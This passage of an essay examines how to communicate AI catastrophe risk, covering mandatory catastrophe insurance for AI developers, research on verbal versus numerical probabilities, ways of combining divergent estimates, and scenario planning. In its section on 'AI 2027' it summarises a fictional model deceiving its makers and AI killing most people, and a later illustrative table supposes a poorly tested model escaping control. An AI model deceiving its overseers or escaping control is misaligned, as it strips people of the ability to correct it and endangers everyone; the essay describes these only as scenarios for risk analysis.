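An AI developer may also have little reason to buy insurance against a catastrophe. Trout starts with judgment-proofness, the legal term for a company's inability to pay for more harm than its assets cover. Suppose a developer worth $50 billion has a 0.1% yearly chance of causing $1 trillion of damage. The expected loss to society is $1 billion a year, but the owners can lose only their $50 billion, so their own expected loss is $50 million a year. A safety measure that costs $80 million a year and halves the risk would save society $500 million a year but the owners only $25 million, so they would not buy it.

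Now suppose the law requires the developer to carry $200 billion of cover at a fair price. The premium is $200 million a year, and the safety measure cuts it by $100 million, so the developer buys the measure. As with a homeowner's flood wall, the requirement works only if the insurer lowers the premium for developers who adopt the measure.

Trout argues that competition further weakens caution. A developer pays for safety research up front while its rivals share the benefit, and companies competing for customers are tempted to spend the money on better products instead. An accident on the scale of the one at Pennsylvania's Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979 would hurt the whole industry's reputation, so each company suffers only part of the damage from its own carelessness. Founders also tend to be overconfident. Companies already lose business when their products often fail customers,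 so Trout considers insurance more useful for rare accidents that hurt outsiders.

Trout therefore proposes a narrow requirement that the main AI developers insure against catastrophic harms that ordinary policies exclude, preferably through a single specialized insurer that they own jointly. That insurer would have reason to inspect its members, pay for safety research and press for stricter rules, because each member would share the cost of another's disaster. Trout would bar a developer from relying solely on its own insurer, because the risk would stay with that developer. He thinks a broader requirement covering everyday AI losses would do less good.

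Insurers do not always make their customers safer. Some have charged too little to win business, and others have rewarded superficial compliance. Trout works for a company that underwrites AI risks, so he has an interest in the idea, although the company did not fund the article. The insurer would also need to choose a probability of catastrophe with almost no past cases to draw on. Nuclear power offers some precedent. Since 1957, American law has combined private insurance for reactors with a limit on their operators' liability.

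A requirement of this kind would apply only to disasters that leave people alive to pay and collect claims. A developer with $200 billion of cover would therefore pay the same premium whether its staff put the chance of extinction at 0.38% or 10%, unless the factors that raise the risk of extinction also raise the risk of smaller accidents. If they do, pricing the smaller accidents would give the developer a reason to reduce both risks.

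## Point estimates, ranges and verbal terms compared

Forecasters can state the chance of a disaster as a single number, a range or a word such as "unlikely". The best choice depends on whether the aim is to convey the intended meaning, earn readers' trust, prompt them to act or help forecasters be more accurate. A format that serves one of these aims well may not serve the others well.

### What readers take the words to mean

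The UN's climate panel assigns fixed probability ranges to its verbal terms, such as above 90% for "very likely". DeSmog describes a study in which 223 volunteers read sentences from the panel's reports and estimated the probability each one conveyed. Three quarters took "very likely" to mean less than 90%, and nearly half took it to mean less than 66%. People also read the panel's terms for low probabilities as closer to 50% than it intends, so they tend to overestimate small risks described in words.

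Readers also disagree with one another about what these terms mean. In *End user and forecaster interpretations of the European Avalanche Danger Scale*, a study of avalanche warnings in Scotland, people put "possible" at 35% on average, "likely" at 59% and "very likely" at 79%, but their answers covered almost the whole probability scale.

Printing the number beside the word helps readers interpret it. Budescu (2016) summarizes an experiment in 24 countries in which people who read phrases such as "very likely (greater than 90%)" gave interpretations closer to the panel's definitions and distinguished better between the terms. But Verma, Howgego and Padma report that only 40% of people shown the figures gave answers matching the definitions. Budescu told them that people's own views of climate change may have influenced their answers.

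Misreading a verbal probability can affect serious decisions. Before the 1961 Bay of Pigs invasion of Cuba, American military chiefs privately put the chance of success at about 30%, but they wrote in their report to President Kennedy that the plan had "a fair chance". Friedman, Baker and colleagues recount that the report's author expected readers to take this to mean "not too good", while Kennedy thought it meant the odds were favourable.

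Verbal scales are especially poor at describing the probability of rare disasters. One set of American intelligence guidelines uses seven terms. If each covers an equal part of the scale, the lowest, "remote", means anything from 0 to 14%. "Remote" would then describe both the superforecasters' 0.38% chance of extinction from AI and Evan Hubinger's 10%.

Verbal terms can also influence whether people think of reasons why an event would happen or reasons why it would not. In *Negative verbal probabilities undermine communication of climate science*, Juanchich, Teigen and colleagues asked people to complete sentences such as "It is unlikely that the area will be flooded, because...". In the first of their eight experiments, 91% gave a reason why the flood would not happen. Only 21% did so when the sentence began with "There is a small possibility", even though people thought both phrases meant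 a chance of 15 to 19%. People were also more likely to think that a scientist was disagreeing with colleagues if the scientist said "unlikely" (53%) rather than "a small possibility" (22%).

### What uncertainty costs in trust

Officials often worry that admitting uncertainty will make people trust them less. To test this, van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues (2020), in *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers*, ran four online experiments with 4,249 people. Some read a single figure, such as the number of unemployed people in Britain. Others read the same figure with a range, or with a statement that it could be somewhat higher or lower. The combined results, in standard deviations, were:

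| Added to the single figure | Change in trust in the number | Change in trust in the source |
|---|---|---|
| Numerical range | −0.15 | −0.03 |
| Verbal statement of uncertainty | −0.55 | −0.21 |

In a group of 100 people ranked by trust, a drop of 0.55 would move someone from the middle to about 29th from the bottom, and a drop of 0.15 would move them to about 44th. Giving a range had no detectable effect on trust in the source.

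The researchers also tested a range on the live BBC News website. Some readers of a story about unemployment saw only that the rate had risen to 3.9%, while others also saw "between 3.7% and 4.1%". Among the 1,531 people who answered questions afterwards, those who had seen the range thought the figure less certain but trusted it and the statisticians just as much. Scimex's *Numbers speak louder than words when communicating uncertainty in statistics* describes a later experiment that used Covid-19 statistics and involved over 10,000 people in 12 countries. A range slightly lowered trust in the number but not in its source, while vague wording lowered trust in both.

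These results may not carry over to AI risk, because most of the figures described past events and the official sources did not contradict one another. Giving a range may reduce trust more when the figure is a forecast. *The effects of communicating uncertainty around statistics, on public trust* cites an experiment in which people who saw a forecast of Covid-19 deaths as a range trusted scientists less than people who saw a single number. The researchers concluded that a range may be more honest but comes "at a cost of eroding public confidence".

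In *Cultivating credibility with probability words and numbers*, Collins and Mandel (2019) replicated an earlier finding that forecasters who give a low probability to a disaster that then happens lose less credibility if they used a number than if they used a word. They found the opposite when the unlikely event did not happen. Since most unlikely disasters don't happen, forecasters will usually look better if they use a word.

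### Whether numbers make forecasters more accurate

A forecaster is well calibrated if, for example, the events she gives a 10% chance happen about 10% of the time. Nobody can check this for human extinction, but researchers can compare verbal and numerical estimates on questions with known answers. In *Behavioral Consequences of Probabilistic Precision*, Friedman, Lerner and Zeckhauser (2017) asked national security officials and members of the public 35 questions about world affairs, such as whether Russia's economy had grown in 2014. Some participants answered in percentages and others chose from seven verbal terms.

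The researchers scored each answer by its squared distance from the truth, so lower scores are better. Someone who gives a false statement a 90% probability scores 0.81, and someone who gives it 70% scores 0.49. The officials who used numbers scored 14% worse on average than those who used words, mostly because they chose probabilities near 0 or 100% too readily. Part of this gap may come from how the researchers converted words into numbers, since two other conversion methods reduced it to 6% and 8%. Among officials who scored better than average for their group, the researchers found no clear difference between words and numbers.

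Training seems a better remedy than returning to verbal terms. Friedman (2025), in *The World is More Uncertain Than You Think*, studied 1,894 security officials and found that two minutes of training significantly improved their judgements. But these studies provide little evidence about rare events. Someone can learn to say 80% instead of 95% and still be unable to tell whether a risk is 1 in 100 or 1 in 10,000.

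### Whether people act on them

In their other experiment, Friedman, Lerner and Zeckhauser described military decisions such as a raid to rescue hostages. In one version, intelligence analysts thought it "likely" that the hostages were in a certain compound and "very likely" that soldiers could then rescue them alive. Other participants read 65% and 80% instead. Multiplying those gives a 52% chance of a successful rescue, which is hard to work out from the words.

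In a group of 199 officials, precise numbers lowered average support for the raid from 5.3 to 4.5 on a seven-point scale and raised support for waiting for more information from 3.1 to 4.1. Many sceptics had feared the opposite, that such numbers would make officials overconfident and too ready to act. Numbers also lowered support for the raid among members of the public, but had no clear overall effect in the main group of 208 officials.

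More caution about a raid doesn't necessarily mean more spending on prevention. An official who reads that a disaster has a 3% chance might also want to wait for more information, and so delay the measures that would prevent it. Wording can also matter. Juanchich and colleagues cite a computer game in which players were less likely to evacuate when a landslide was described as "unlikely" than when it was described as having "a small probability". But in one of their own experiments, with 802 people, wording made no difference to how concerned people were about global warming.

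### Ellsberg's urns and insurers' prices

A range can change people's decisions even if its midpoint equals the single number it replaces. In 1961, Daniel Ellsberg described two urns, each with 100 balls. The first has 50 red and 50 black balls, and the second has an unknown mix of the two colors. Most people choose the first urn when offered a prize for drawing red, and choose it again when the prize is for drawing black. Choosing it for red would make sense if they thought fewer than half the balls in the second urn were red, and choosing it for black would make sense if they thought fewer than half were black. These beliefs contradict each other, so no single probability explains both choices. Economists call this dislike of unknown odds ambiguity aversion.

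Insurers show it in their prices. Kunreuther, Hogarth and Meszaros (1993), in *Insurer Ambiguity and Market Failure*, reported a survey in which actuaries priced a warranty against a $100 repair on 100,000 computers. In one version, either all the computers would need the repair or none would. The table shows the typical price per computer, depending on whether experts agreed on the probability:

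| Best estimate of the probability | Expected loss | Price if experts agree | Price if the probability is ambiguous |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | $0.10 | $0.10 | $1.00 |
| 1% | $1.00 | $1.22 | $11.11 |
| 10% | $10.00 | $12.50 | $25.00 |

Ambiguity doubled the actuaries' price when the probability was 10%, but multiplied it by nine or ten at the lower probabilities. Only 14 to 22 actuaries answered each version, so the exact ratios are unreliable. In a separate survey, underwriters, who decide which risks to accept, priced cover for a 1% chance that an underground chemical tank would leak and cause $1 million of damage. Their average price was $17,500 when the probability was well established and $27,000 when it was ambiguous.

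Some of the extra charge can be sensible. An insurer with 100,000 independent policies and a known 1% risk can expect about 1,000 claims. If the risk could equally well be 0.5% or 1.5%, it should prepare for either 500 or 1,500. But this difference can't explain the warranty prices in the table, because one event would break all the computers or none, and the insurer's chance of paying would still average 1%.

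Ambiguity about a danger can make people value protection more, but ambiguity about a remedy seems to make them value it less. In *Alternative Presentations of Overall and Statistical Uncertainty for Adults' Understanding*, people read about a trial of wearing glasses to avoid catching Covid-19. Those who also read how uncertain the results were became less willing to wear glasses during a surge in cases. With AI, both the danger and the effect of safety work are uncertain, so publishing a range for the danger alone could raise support for prevention more than reporting the uncertainty in both.

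### An agreed range and a disagreement

"Between 0.5% and 2%" can mean that every expert accepts the whole range, or that one expert says 0.5% and another says 2%. *Communicating about Uncertainty in Climate Change, Part II*, from Shaping Tomorrow's World, points out that a published range does not show which is meant.

Smithson's *Conflict Aversion* (1999) showed that people generally find experts who contradict one another less credible than experts who agree on something vague. People strongly preferred vague agreement when the possible outcome was good, but were almost evenly split when it was bad. If the bad outcome was likely, they tended to prefer disagreement, perhaps because one of the experts offered some hope. The more recent *Conflictive Uncertainty* also found that conflict reduced credibility. People rated the credibility of sources of medical information at 49 out of 100 when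 the sources were vague and 38 when they conflicted. For doctors, the ratings were 62 and 51.

In *Is Imprecise Knowledge Better than Conflicting Expertise?*, Cabantous, Hilton and colleagues (2011) asked 80 American insurance professionals to price cover for a $100,000 loss. Two firms of risk modellers either agreed that the probability of the loss was 1%, agreed on a range of 0.5% to 2%, or disagreed, with one estimating 0.5% and the other 2%. Compared with the agreed 1%, average one-year premiums were 25% higher for the range and 30% higher for the disagreement. The difference between the range and the disagreement was too small to distinguish from chance. Insurers charged more for disagreement than for a range when pricing floods and hurricanes, though not clearly so, and less when pricing house fires.

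The experiment is weaker evidence of ambiguity aversion than it seems. The average of 0.5% and 2% is 1.25%, so an insurer who doesn't dislike ambiguity could also charge 25% more. Cabantous and colleagues tried to allow for this, but they used an expected loss of $1,125 instead of $1,250 (1.25% of $100,000). But median premiums rose by at least 50%, so many of the insurers probably did dislike the ambiguity.

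Estimates of AI risk are better reported as a disagreement than as an agreed range. The Forecasting Research Institute's sceptics and concerned forecasters, for example, stayed far apart, at 0.12% and 20%. Reporting "0.12% to 20%" would suggest that both groups thought the risk could lie anywhere in that range, which neither group said. Many individuals are also unsure of their own figures, but better evidence about AI might reduce that uncertainty without reducing the disagreement, or the reverse.

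### Combining 0.4%, 3% and 20%

Suppose three sources put the chance of human extinction from AI by 2100 at 0.4%, 3% and 20%. A government is considering a $200 billion programme that would remove a thousandth of the risk. With 330 million Americans valued at $14.2 million each, and no discounting, the programme is worth its cost if the risk is above about 4.3%. The government's adviser could report the three estimates in several ways:

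| Report | Figure | Spending it justifies | What it invites the government to do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 7.8% | $366 billion | Fund the programme |
| Median | 3% | $141 billion | Reject it |
| Range | 0.4% to 20% | $19 billion to $937 billion | Wait, or choose an end |
| List | 0.4%, 3%, 20% | $19 billion, $141 billion, $937 billion | Ask why the sources differ |

As with the survey of AI researchers, the mean suits someone who trusts every source equally. The highest estimate contributes 6.7 of the mean's 7.8 percentage points, while lowering the smallest estimate from 0.4% to 0.04% would reduce the mean by only 0.12 points. The median ignores how far the other estimates are from the middle, so it would stay at 3% even if the highest estimate were 90%.

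A third way to average the estimates is to take their geometric mean, the cube root of their product, which is 2.9%. This suits cases where a source is as likely to be ten times too high as ten times too low. But the government's expected loss is proportional to the probability itself, so if it gives each source a one in three chance of being right, using the geometric mean will lead it to spend too little.

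A mean can give sources different weights. Suppose a legislator trusts the two lower sources equally and the highest less. She should fund the programme if she thinks the 20% estimate has more than about a 14% chance of being right. She and a colleague who wants to reject the programme could then argue about the evidence for that estimate, which is more useful than arguing over whether to report the mean or the median.

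The choice between an ordinary and a geometric mean matters less when estimates are close together. KUNC's *In Facing National Security Dilemmas, CIA Puts Probabilities Into Words* (2014) describes how American officials gave President Obama different probabilities that Osama bin Laden was in the compound that soldiers later raided. The CIA's deputy director said 60% and some analysts said 40%. Obama reportedly treated the odds as about even. The ordinary mean of 60% and 40% is 50%, and the geometric mean is 49%.

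### How ranges go wrong

Readers can pick whichever end of a range suits them. An opponent of the $200 billion programme can truthfully quote 0.4%, and a supporter can quote 20%. Van der Bles and colleagues cite research in which people's views on climate change and gun laws affected which values within a range they thought most likely. In their own experiment on immigration statistics, people's attitudes to immigration did not change how a range affected their trust in the number. People with different attitudes may therefore trust a range equally but still take different numbers from it.

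Some readers take a range as a sign of incompetence. *Communicating uncertainty about facts, numbers and science* reviews studies in which 25 to 49% of people thought a range showed honesty and competence, while 8 to 20% thought it showed dishonesty and incompetence. According to *Uncertainty communication, trust and health promotion*, people may respond better to narrow ranges than to wide ones. That would be a problem for AI, where the highest figure in the example is 50 times the lowest.

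A wide range may work better when it comes with a central figure. In one experiment by van der Bles and colleagues, people read that unemployment had fallen by 116,000, with a range from 17,000 to 215,000. The range did not noticeably lower their trust in the number, but trust fell among others who saw the same range without the 116,000. Japan's earthquake panel kept no central figure when it switched to ranges, which confused at least one mayor.

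A range of opinions can also widen as more opinions are added, whereas a statistical range usually narrows as researchers collect more data. Adding the sceptics' 0.12% and Geoffrey Hinton's 50% to the three estimates would widen the range from 0.4–20% to 0.12–50%, even though what is known about AI would not have changed.

### False certainty and the need for one number

The economist Charles Manski has long criticized what he calls "incredible certitude", meaning exact predictions that rest on weakly supported assumptions. One of his examples is the US Congressional Budget Office, which gives Congress a single ten-year cost estimate for a bill, even when nobody can predict how people will respond to the law. Stronger assumptions produce a more precise answer but make it less believable. In the AI example, the 7.8% depends on the assumption that the three sources deserve equal trust, and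 someone who sees only the 7.8% cannot question that assumption.

Manski also disputes that officials need a single number to decide. Under minimax regret, one rule he has studied, officials choose the option whose worst possible mistake is smallest. If the true risk is 0.4%, funding the $200 billion programme wastes $181 billion. If it is 20%, rejecting the programme gives up a net benefit of $737 billion. Officials following the rule would therefore fund it. But the choice depends on the ends of the range, and if the highest estimate were 7%, they would reject the programme. That gives advocates on both sides a reason to find or invent a more extreme estimate.

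Manski tells a story about President Lyndon Johnson, who supposedly responded to an economist's range with "Ranges are for cattle. Give me a number." Johnson had a point, because a government must either fund the programme or not. If it decides on expected value, it has to judge whether the risk is above or below 4.3%. An adviser who gives only a range leaves that judgement to politicians, who may know less about AI and have stronger reasons to choose the end of the range that suits them.

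The adviser can answer most of Manski's objection and still provide a usable number. She could report 7.8% as the average of 0.4%, 3% and 20%, name the three sources, and explain that she weighted them equally because none has a record of predicting comparable events. She should add that the programme is worth funding only if the risk is above 4.3%, and that two of the three estimates are below that.

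## Scenarios as an alternative to probabilities

A government that accepts the adviser's 7.8% estimate still doesn't know how the catastrophe would happen or where to intervene. A scenario, a description of the sequence of events leading to an outcome, can provide both. Similarly, the homeowner can't work out what to buy just from knowing that she has a 1% chance of a flood. If an engineer explains that a cloudburst would overwhelm the drain in her street, send water through the basement window and ruin the boiler, she can seal the window or move the boiler upstairs.

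A scenario describes how a catastrophe could happen, so planners can use it to identify measures that might lower the risk. But the same causal detail can make the catastrophe seem more likely than it is.

### Why detail makes an event seem likelier

In *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning* (1983), Tversky and Kahneman asked 245 Canadian students about disasters in the coming year. Half estimated the chance of a flood somewhere in North America that would drown more than 1,000 people. The others estimated the chance that an earthquake in California would cause such a flood. The geometric mean of the answers was 2.2% for a flood from any cause and 3.1% for one caused by an earthquake. The second kind of flood is one case of the first, so it cannot be more probable. Psychologists call this mistake the conjunction fallacy.

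Professionals also judged a combination of events to be more likely than one of those events alone. At a forecasting congress in Istanbul, some of the 115 participants put the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would suspend diplomatic relations in 1983 at 0.14%. Others put the chance of both a suspension of relations and a Russian invasion of Poland at 0.47%.

The invasion gives a reason for the break in relations. People can judge the chance of a break after an invasion more easily than the chance of both events, and Tversky and Kahneman suggest that they anchor on the first figure, which is higher. This error can be larger in a long scenario. If each of ten steps is 80% likely once the previous ones have happened, the whole sequence has only an 11% chance.

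Amos Tversky and Derek Koehler offered a more general explanation in *Support Theory* (1994). In their account, people assign probabilities to descriptions of events, and two descriptions of the same event can get different probabilities. They compare the evidence that comes to mind for a description H with the evidence for its alternative A:

**judged probability of H = s(H) ÷ (s(H) + s(A))**

Suppose the words "an AI catastrophe" bring to mind one unit of supporting evidence and "no catastrophe" brings to mind 19, which gives a judged probability of 1 in 20, or 5%. A writer then replaces the first phrase with "an engineered virus, an attack on power grids, a loss of control over AI or any other AI catastrophe", and the list brings to mind two units. The judged probability rises to 9.5%, although the event is the same. Listing the ways in which things could go well would lower it again.

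Redelmeier, Koehler and colleagues (1995), in *Probability Judgment in Medicine*, found this effect among doctors. They gave 52 Israeli specialists the case of a 67-year-old man with a heart attack, and each estimated the chance of one of four outcomes, from death in hospital to survival for more than ten years. Exactly one of the four had to happen, but the average estimates added up to 164%. When medical students estimated the chances of just two outcomes, surviving the hospital stay or dying during it, their estimates added up to 99%. The specialists had apparently given too little weight to the outcomes their question didn't name.

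A longer list can also change what people do. Redelmeier and colleagues described a woman with a fever and a headache to 148 medical students. When the description named only sinusitis as a possible cause, 20% would have ordered a brain scan. When it also named four more serious conditions, 32% would have. Similarly, *Framing, Probability Distortions, and Insurance Decisions* (Johnson, Hershey and colleagues, 1993) found that people would pay more for hospital insurance covering "any disease or accident" than for one covering "any reason", which includes both.

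The higher estimate may be the better one, because a list can remind a doctor of a disease she had forgotten. Detail can also lower estimates. In 2004 Steven Sloman and colleagues found that describing a broad category through unusual examples could make people judge it less probable. Illustrating AI risk with a far-fetched case may therefore worry readers less than giving no example.

### Imagining an event

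Readers of a scenario have to picture it, and picturing an event can make it seem more likely. Before the 1976 American election, Carroll asked 97 students to imagine either Jimmy Carter or Gerald Ford winning (*The Effect of Imagining an Event on Expectations for the Event*, 1978). Students who imagined Carter winning thought a Carter victory was more likely than students who imagined Ford winning did. Asking students to explain the imagined result as well made no difference. In a second experiment, imagining a good season for a college football team made students more likely to predict that the team would be invited to a major bowl game, but did not change their predictions of its record.

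Larry Gregory, Robert Cialdini and Kathleen Carpenter went further in 1982 by measuring behaviour. They asked some homeowners to imagine themselves enjoying cable television and gave others only information about it. About 47% of the first group later subscribed, compared with about 20% of the second. This is good evidence that imagining something can lead people to spend money, but the effect may not extend to a flood wall, which costs far more than cable television and isn't bought for enjoyment.

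The effect also depends on how easy the event is to picture. Sherman, Cialdini and colleagues (2012), in *Imagining Can Heighten or Lower the Perceived Likelihood of Contracting a Disease*, had students imagine catching an illness. This made the illness seem more likely when the symptoms were familiar, such as headaches, but less likely when they were hard to picture, such as an inflamed liver. Human extinction may also be hard to picture, so asking people to imagine it could make it seem less likely.

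None of these experiments described the same risk to one group with a scenario and to another with a number, then asked both groups to pay for prevention. Such direct comparisons are scarce, so the claim that stories influence people more than statistics do is less certain for prevention than it sounds.

### The dispute over climate scenarios

Climate scientists have argued for 25 years about whether scenarios should carry probabilities. In 2000 the IPCC, the UN's climate panel, published 40 scenarios of greenhouse gas emissions up to 2100 and declined to call any of them most likely. It regarded scenarios as a way to study systems that are "inherently unpredictable".

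The climatologist Stephen Schneider objected in *What is 'dangerous' climate change?* (2001) that policymakers must know how likely global warming is before they can combat it. If experts refused to judge the likelihood, people with less knowledge would do so. Some users of the scenarios treated them all as equally likely, which is also a probability judgement that few experts would defend.

Grubler and Nakicenovic (2001), who helped develop the scenarios, replied two months later in *Identifying dangers in an uncertain climate*. They wanted scientists to study all the potential outcomes and not guess which was most likely. Future emissions depend on what people decide, and a published forecast can influence those decisions. Kandlikar, Risbey and Dessai (2005), in *Representing and communicating deep uncertainty in climate-change assessments*, add that the standard method assumes analysts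 know every possible outcome beforehand. Scenarios have the same problem, since they leave out any outcome nobody thought of.

Officials can still evaluate policies quantitatively without stated probabilities. *Characterizing Climate-Change Uncertainties for Decision-Makers* (Lempert, Nakicenovic and colleagues, 2004) recommends starting with a policy and looking for the futures in which it fails. A computer runs the policy through thousands of scenarios to identify those where it does badly, and officials then look for a cheap way to protect against them. For the few dangers that remain, analysts work out how likely each would have to be before another policy became the better choice. The adviser's 4.3% threshold for the $200 billion programme is one such figure, and politicians can use it without first agreeing on p(doom).

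Lempert and colleagues acknowledge that this method also depends on judgement, because someone chooses the models and scenarios. An analyst who leaves out a dangerous scenario can make a poor policy look safe.

By its 2007 report, the IPCC was setting out both positions without choosing between them. The way people used a later scenario supports Schneider's position. RCP8.5, published in 2011, was the highest of four standard pathways for greenhouse gases, and many researchers and journalists came to treat it as "business as usual". In 2020 Zeke Hausfather and Glen Peters objected in *Nature* that it required a fivefold increase in coal use by 2100. It led to nearly 5°C of warming, while existing policies pointed to about 3°C. Christopher Schwalm and colleagues replied that total emissions since 2005 had closely followed the pathway and that it remained useful up to the middle of the century.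 Both arguments can be right because the pathways differ most after 2050.

A label such as "unlikely after 2050" would have prevented much of the confusion. But experts in 2011 may well have chosen a different one, since coal use had been growing quickly for a decade. Schneider was right that users would supply their own probabilities, but official ones might still have been inaccurate. EDHEC Climate Institute's *How to Assign Probabilities to Climate Scenarios* (2025) shows that demand for scenario probabilities has continued.

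In 2018, Theodore Shepherd and colleagues proposed a compromise they call a storyline. It is a physically consistent account of a past event or a plausible future one, with no probability assigned in advance. For example, Dutch planners could replay the storm of 1953 with today's higher sea level and see which dikes fail, without knowing how often such a storm will come. Shepherd and colleagues argue that people find it easier to respond to events than to probabilities, and that planners can work backwards from a weak point. A storyline is well suited to finding a weak dike, but deciding whether to repair that dike or another one still requires some idea of how often each would fail.

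### "AI 2027"

The best-known scenario of an AI catastrophe is "AI 2027", which Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, and four co-authors published in April 2025. It describes month by month how a fictional American company automates its own research and how China steals one of its models. In October 2027, after signs that the newest model is deceiving its makers, a committee has to decide whether to slow down. In one ending the company continues at full speed, and AI kills nearly everyone in 2030. In the other it slows down, and a small group of people keeps control.

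A reader who accepts this story can see at least two ways to intervene, through better protection against theft and outside oversight of the committee. A reader couldn't get either idea from Evan Hubinger's 10% estimate. But people can agree on a sequence of events and disagree about what to do. Vice President JD Vance told Ross Douthat of the *New York Times* in May 2025 that he had read the scenario. Asked whether the government could pause AI if it seemed to be getting out of control, he said he didn't know, because China might not pause too. The story presents the race as a danger, but readers can also take it as a reason to go faster.

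Critics mostly attacked "AI 2027" as a forecast. Ali Farhadi, then head of the Allen Institute for AI, told the *New York Times* that it did not seem grounded in scientific evidence. The blogger titotal argued that the growth curve assumed in the accompanying forecasting model produced an early date almost regardless of the data. "AI 2027" had invited this treatment by putting a year in its title and presenting its story as a best guess.

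A note added to *AI 2027* in November 2025 explains that 2027 was its authors' most likely year for human-level AI when they published, and that their median dates were somewhat later. The most likely year can come before the median. Someone might give 2027 a 20% chance, more than any other year, and still think there is a 60% chance that human-level AI arrives after 2028. The authors moved their dates later during 2025, which *The Guardian* reported as a delay to AI's possible destruction of humanity, and moved them earlier again in 2026. Neither change has much bearing on whether a stolen or deceptive model would be dangerous.

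Eliezer Yudkowsky had warned years earlier that the conjunction fallacy applies to this kind of writing. In his essay *Conjunction Fallacy*, he asks readers how many details their favourite futurist adds to a prediction. The chance that events will follow "AI 2027" exactly is close to zero. A critic who therefore dismisses the danger makes the opposite mistake, because a catastrophe could happen in many other ways whose probabilities add up. Tversky and Kahneman also warned that people who judge by scenarios overrate an outcome that follows from one chain of likely steps and underrate an equally probable one that could come about in many unlikely ways.

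### Whether disaster exercises change spending

Emergency planners use scenarios more than most people do. In 2008, for example, USGS and its partners published ShakeOut, a detailed scenario in which a magnitude 7.8 earthquake in southern California kills about 1,800 people and causes $213 billion in losses. Lucy Jones, the seismologist who led the project, spent 2014 advising the mayor of Los Angeles, and they used the scenario to identify the city's weakest points. In October 2015 the city passed a law requiring owners to strengthen about 15,000 wood-frame and concrete buildings.

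The scenario probably mattered, since it had shown which kinds of building would collapse, but there were other influences. The *Los Angeles Times* had investigated the concrete buildings in 2013, and an expert had worked in the mayor's office for a year. Officials also had scientists' estimate of a 59% chance of an earthquake of at least magnitude 6.7 on the southern San Andreas fault within 30 years.

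ARkStorm, a companion scenario from 2011, describes weeks of storms that flood much of California, force 1.5 million people to evacuate and cost about $725 billion. Local agencies have used it in exercises, but laws or budgets that resulted from it are harder to identify. A single owner can strengthen a building, whereas protecting the Central Valley from floods takes many agencies and a great deal of public money.

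Disaster exercises can achieve little. In July 2004 officials rehearsed their response to Hurricane Pam, an imaginary storm that flooded New Orleans and killed more than 60,000 people. FEMA then cancelled most of the follow-up sessions because it could not find the money for travel. Hurricane Katrina struck 13 months after the exercise. British ministers likewise left much of the work from their 2016 pandemic exercise undone. In both cases officials had a vivid account of the disaster and a list of gaps to fix, but unlike with building owners in Los Angeles, nobody was required to pay for the fixes by a set date.

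### Attaching a probability to a scenario

A scenario with probabilities can show how much a particular measure would achieve. Take an AI scenario with four steps and invented figures:

| Step | Chance if the earlier steps happen | Chance of getting this far |
|---|---|---|
| Thieves copy an advanced model | 30% | 30% |
| A race leads developers to cut testing | 50% | 15% |
| A poorly tested model escapes control | 20% | 3% |
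| It causes a catastrophe before anyone stops it | 50% | 1.5% |

If better security lowered the chance of theft from 30% to 29%, the chance of this catastrophe would fall from 1.5% to 1.45%. A cost-benefit calculation needs that drop of 0.05 percentage points, which could not be calculated from a p(doom) or from the story without probabilities.

The figures also help a reader see what the story leaves out. If there is a 25% chance that developers would cut testing even without a theft, the total risk is 3.25%, and the same security measure lowers it by only 0.025 percentage points. A reader who knew only the original story would think the measure was twice as valuable as it is.

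Estimating the parts separately also protects against the conjunction fallacy. Tversky and Kahneman asked students what percentage of men had had a heart attack, and what percentage were over 55 and had had one. The second figure can't be higher than the first, but 65% of students gave a higher one. When students first estimated how many men were over 55, only 31% made this mistake. Asking how many men out of 100, instead of what percentage, reduced the error rate to 25%, and the two changes together reduced it to 11%.

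These questions were about groups of people who could be counted, unlike AI catastrophes. Multiplying four guesses together produces another guess, and a table can make them all look more reliable than they are. Lempert and colleagues call treating abstract numbers as real "misplaced concreteness". A forecaster can reduce the danger by describing good outcomes in as much detail as bad ones, as Redelmeier and colleagues advise doctors to do with competing diagnoses. She should also give the probability of a catastrophe by any route alongside that of the one she describes, so that readers don't mistake the 1.5% for the whole risk.
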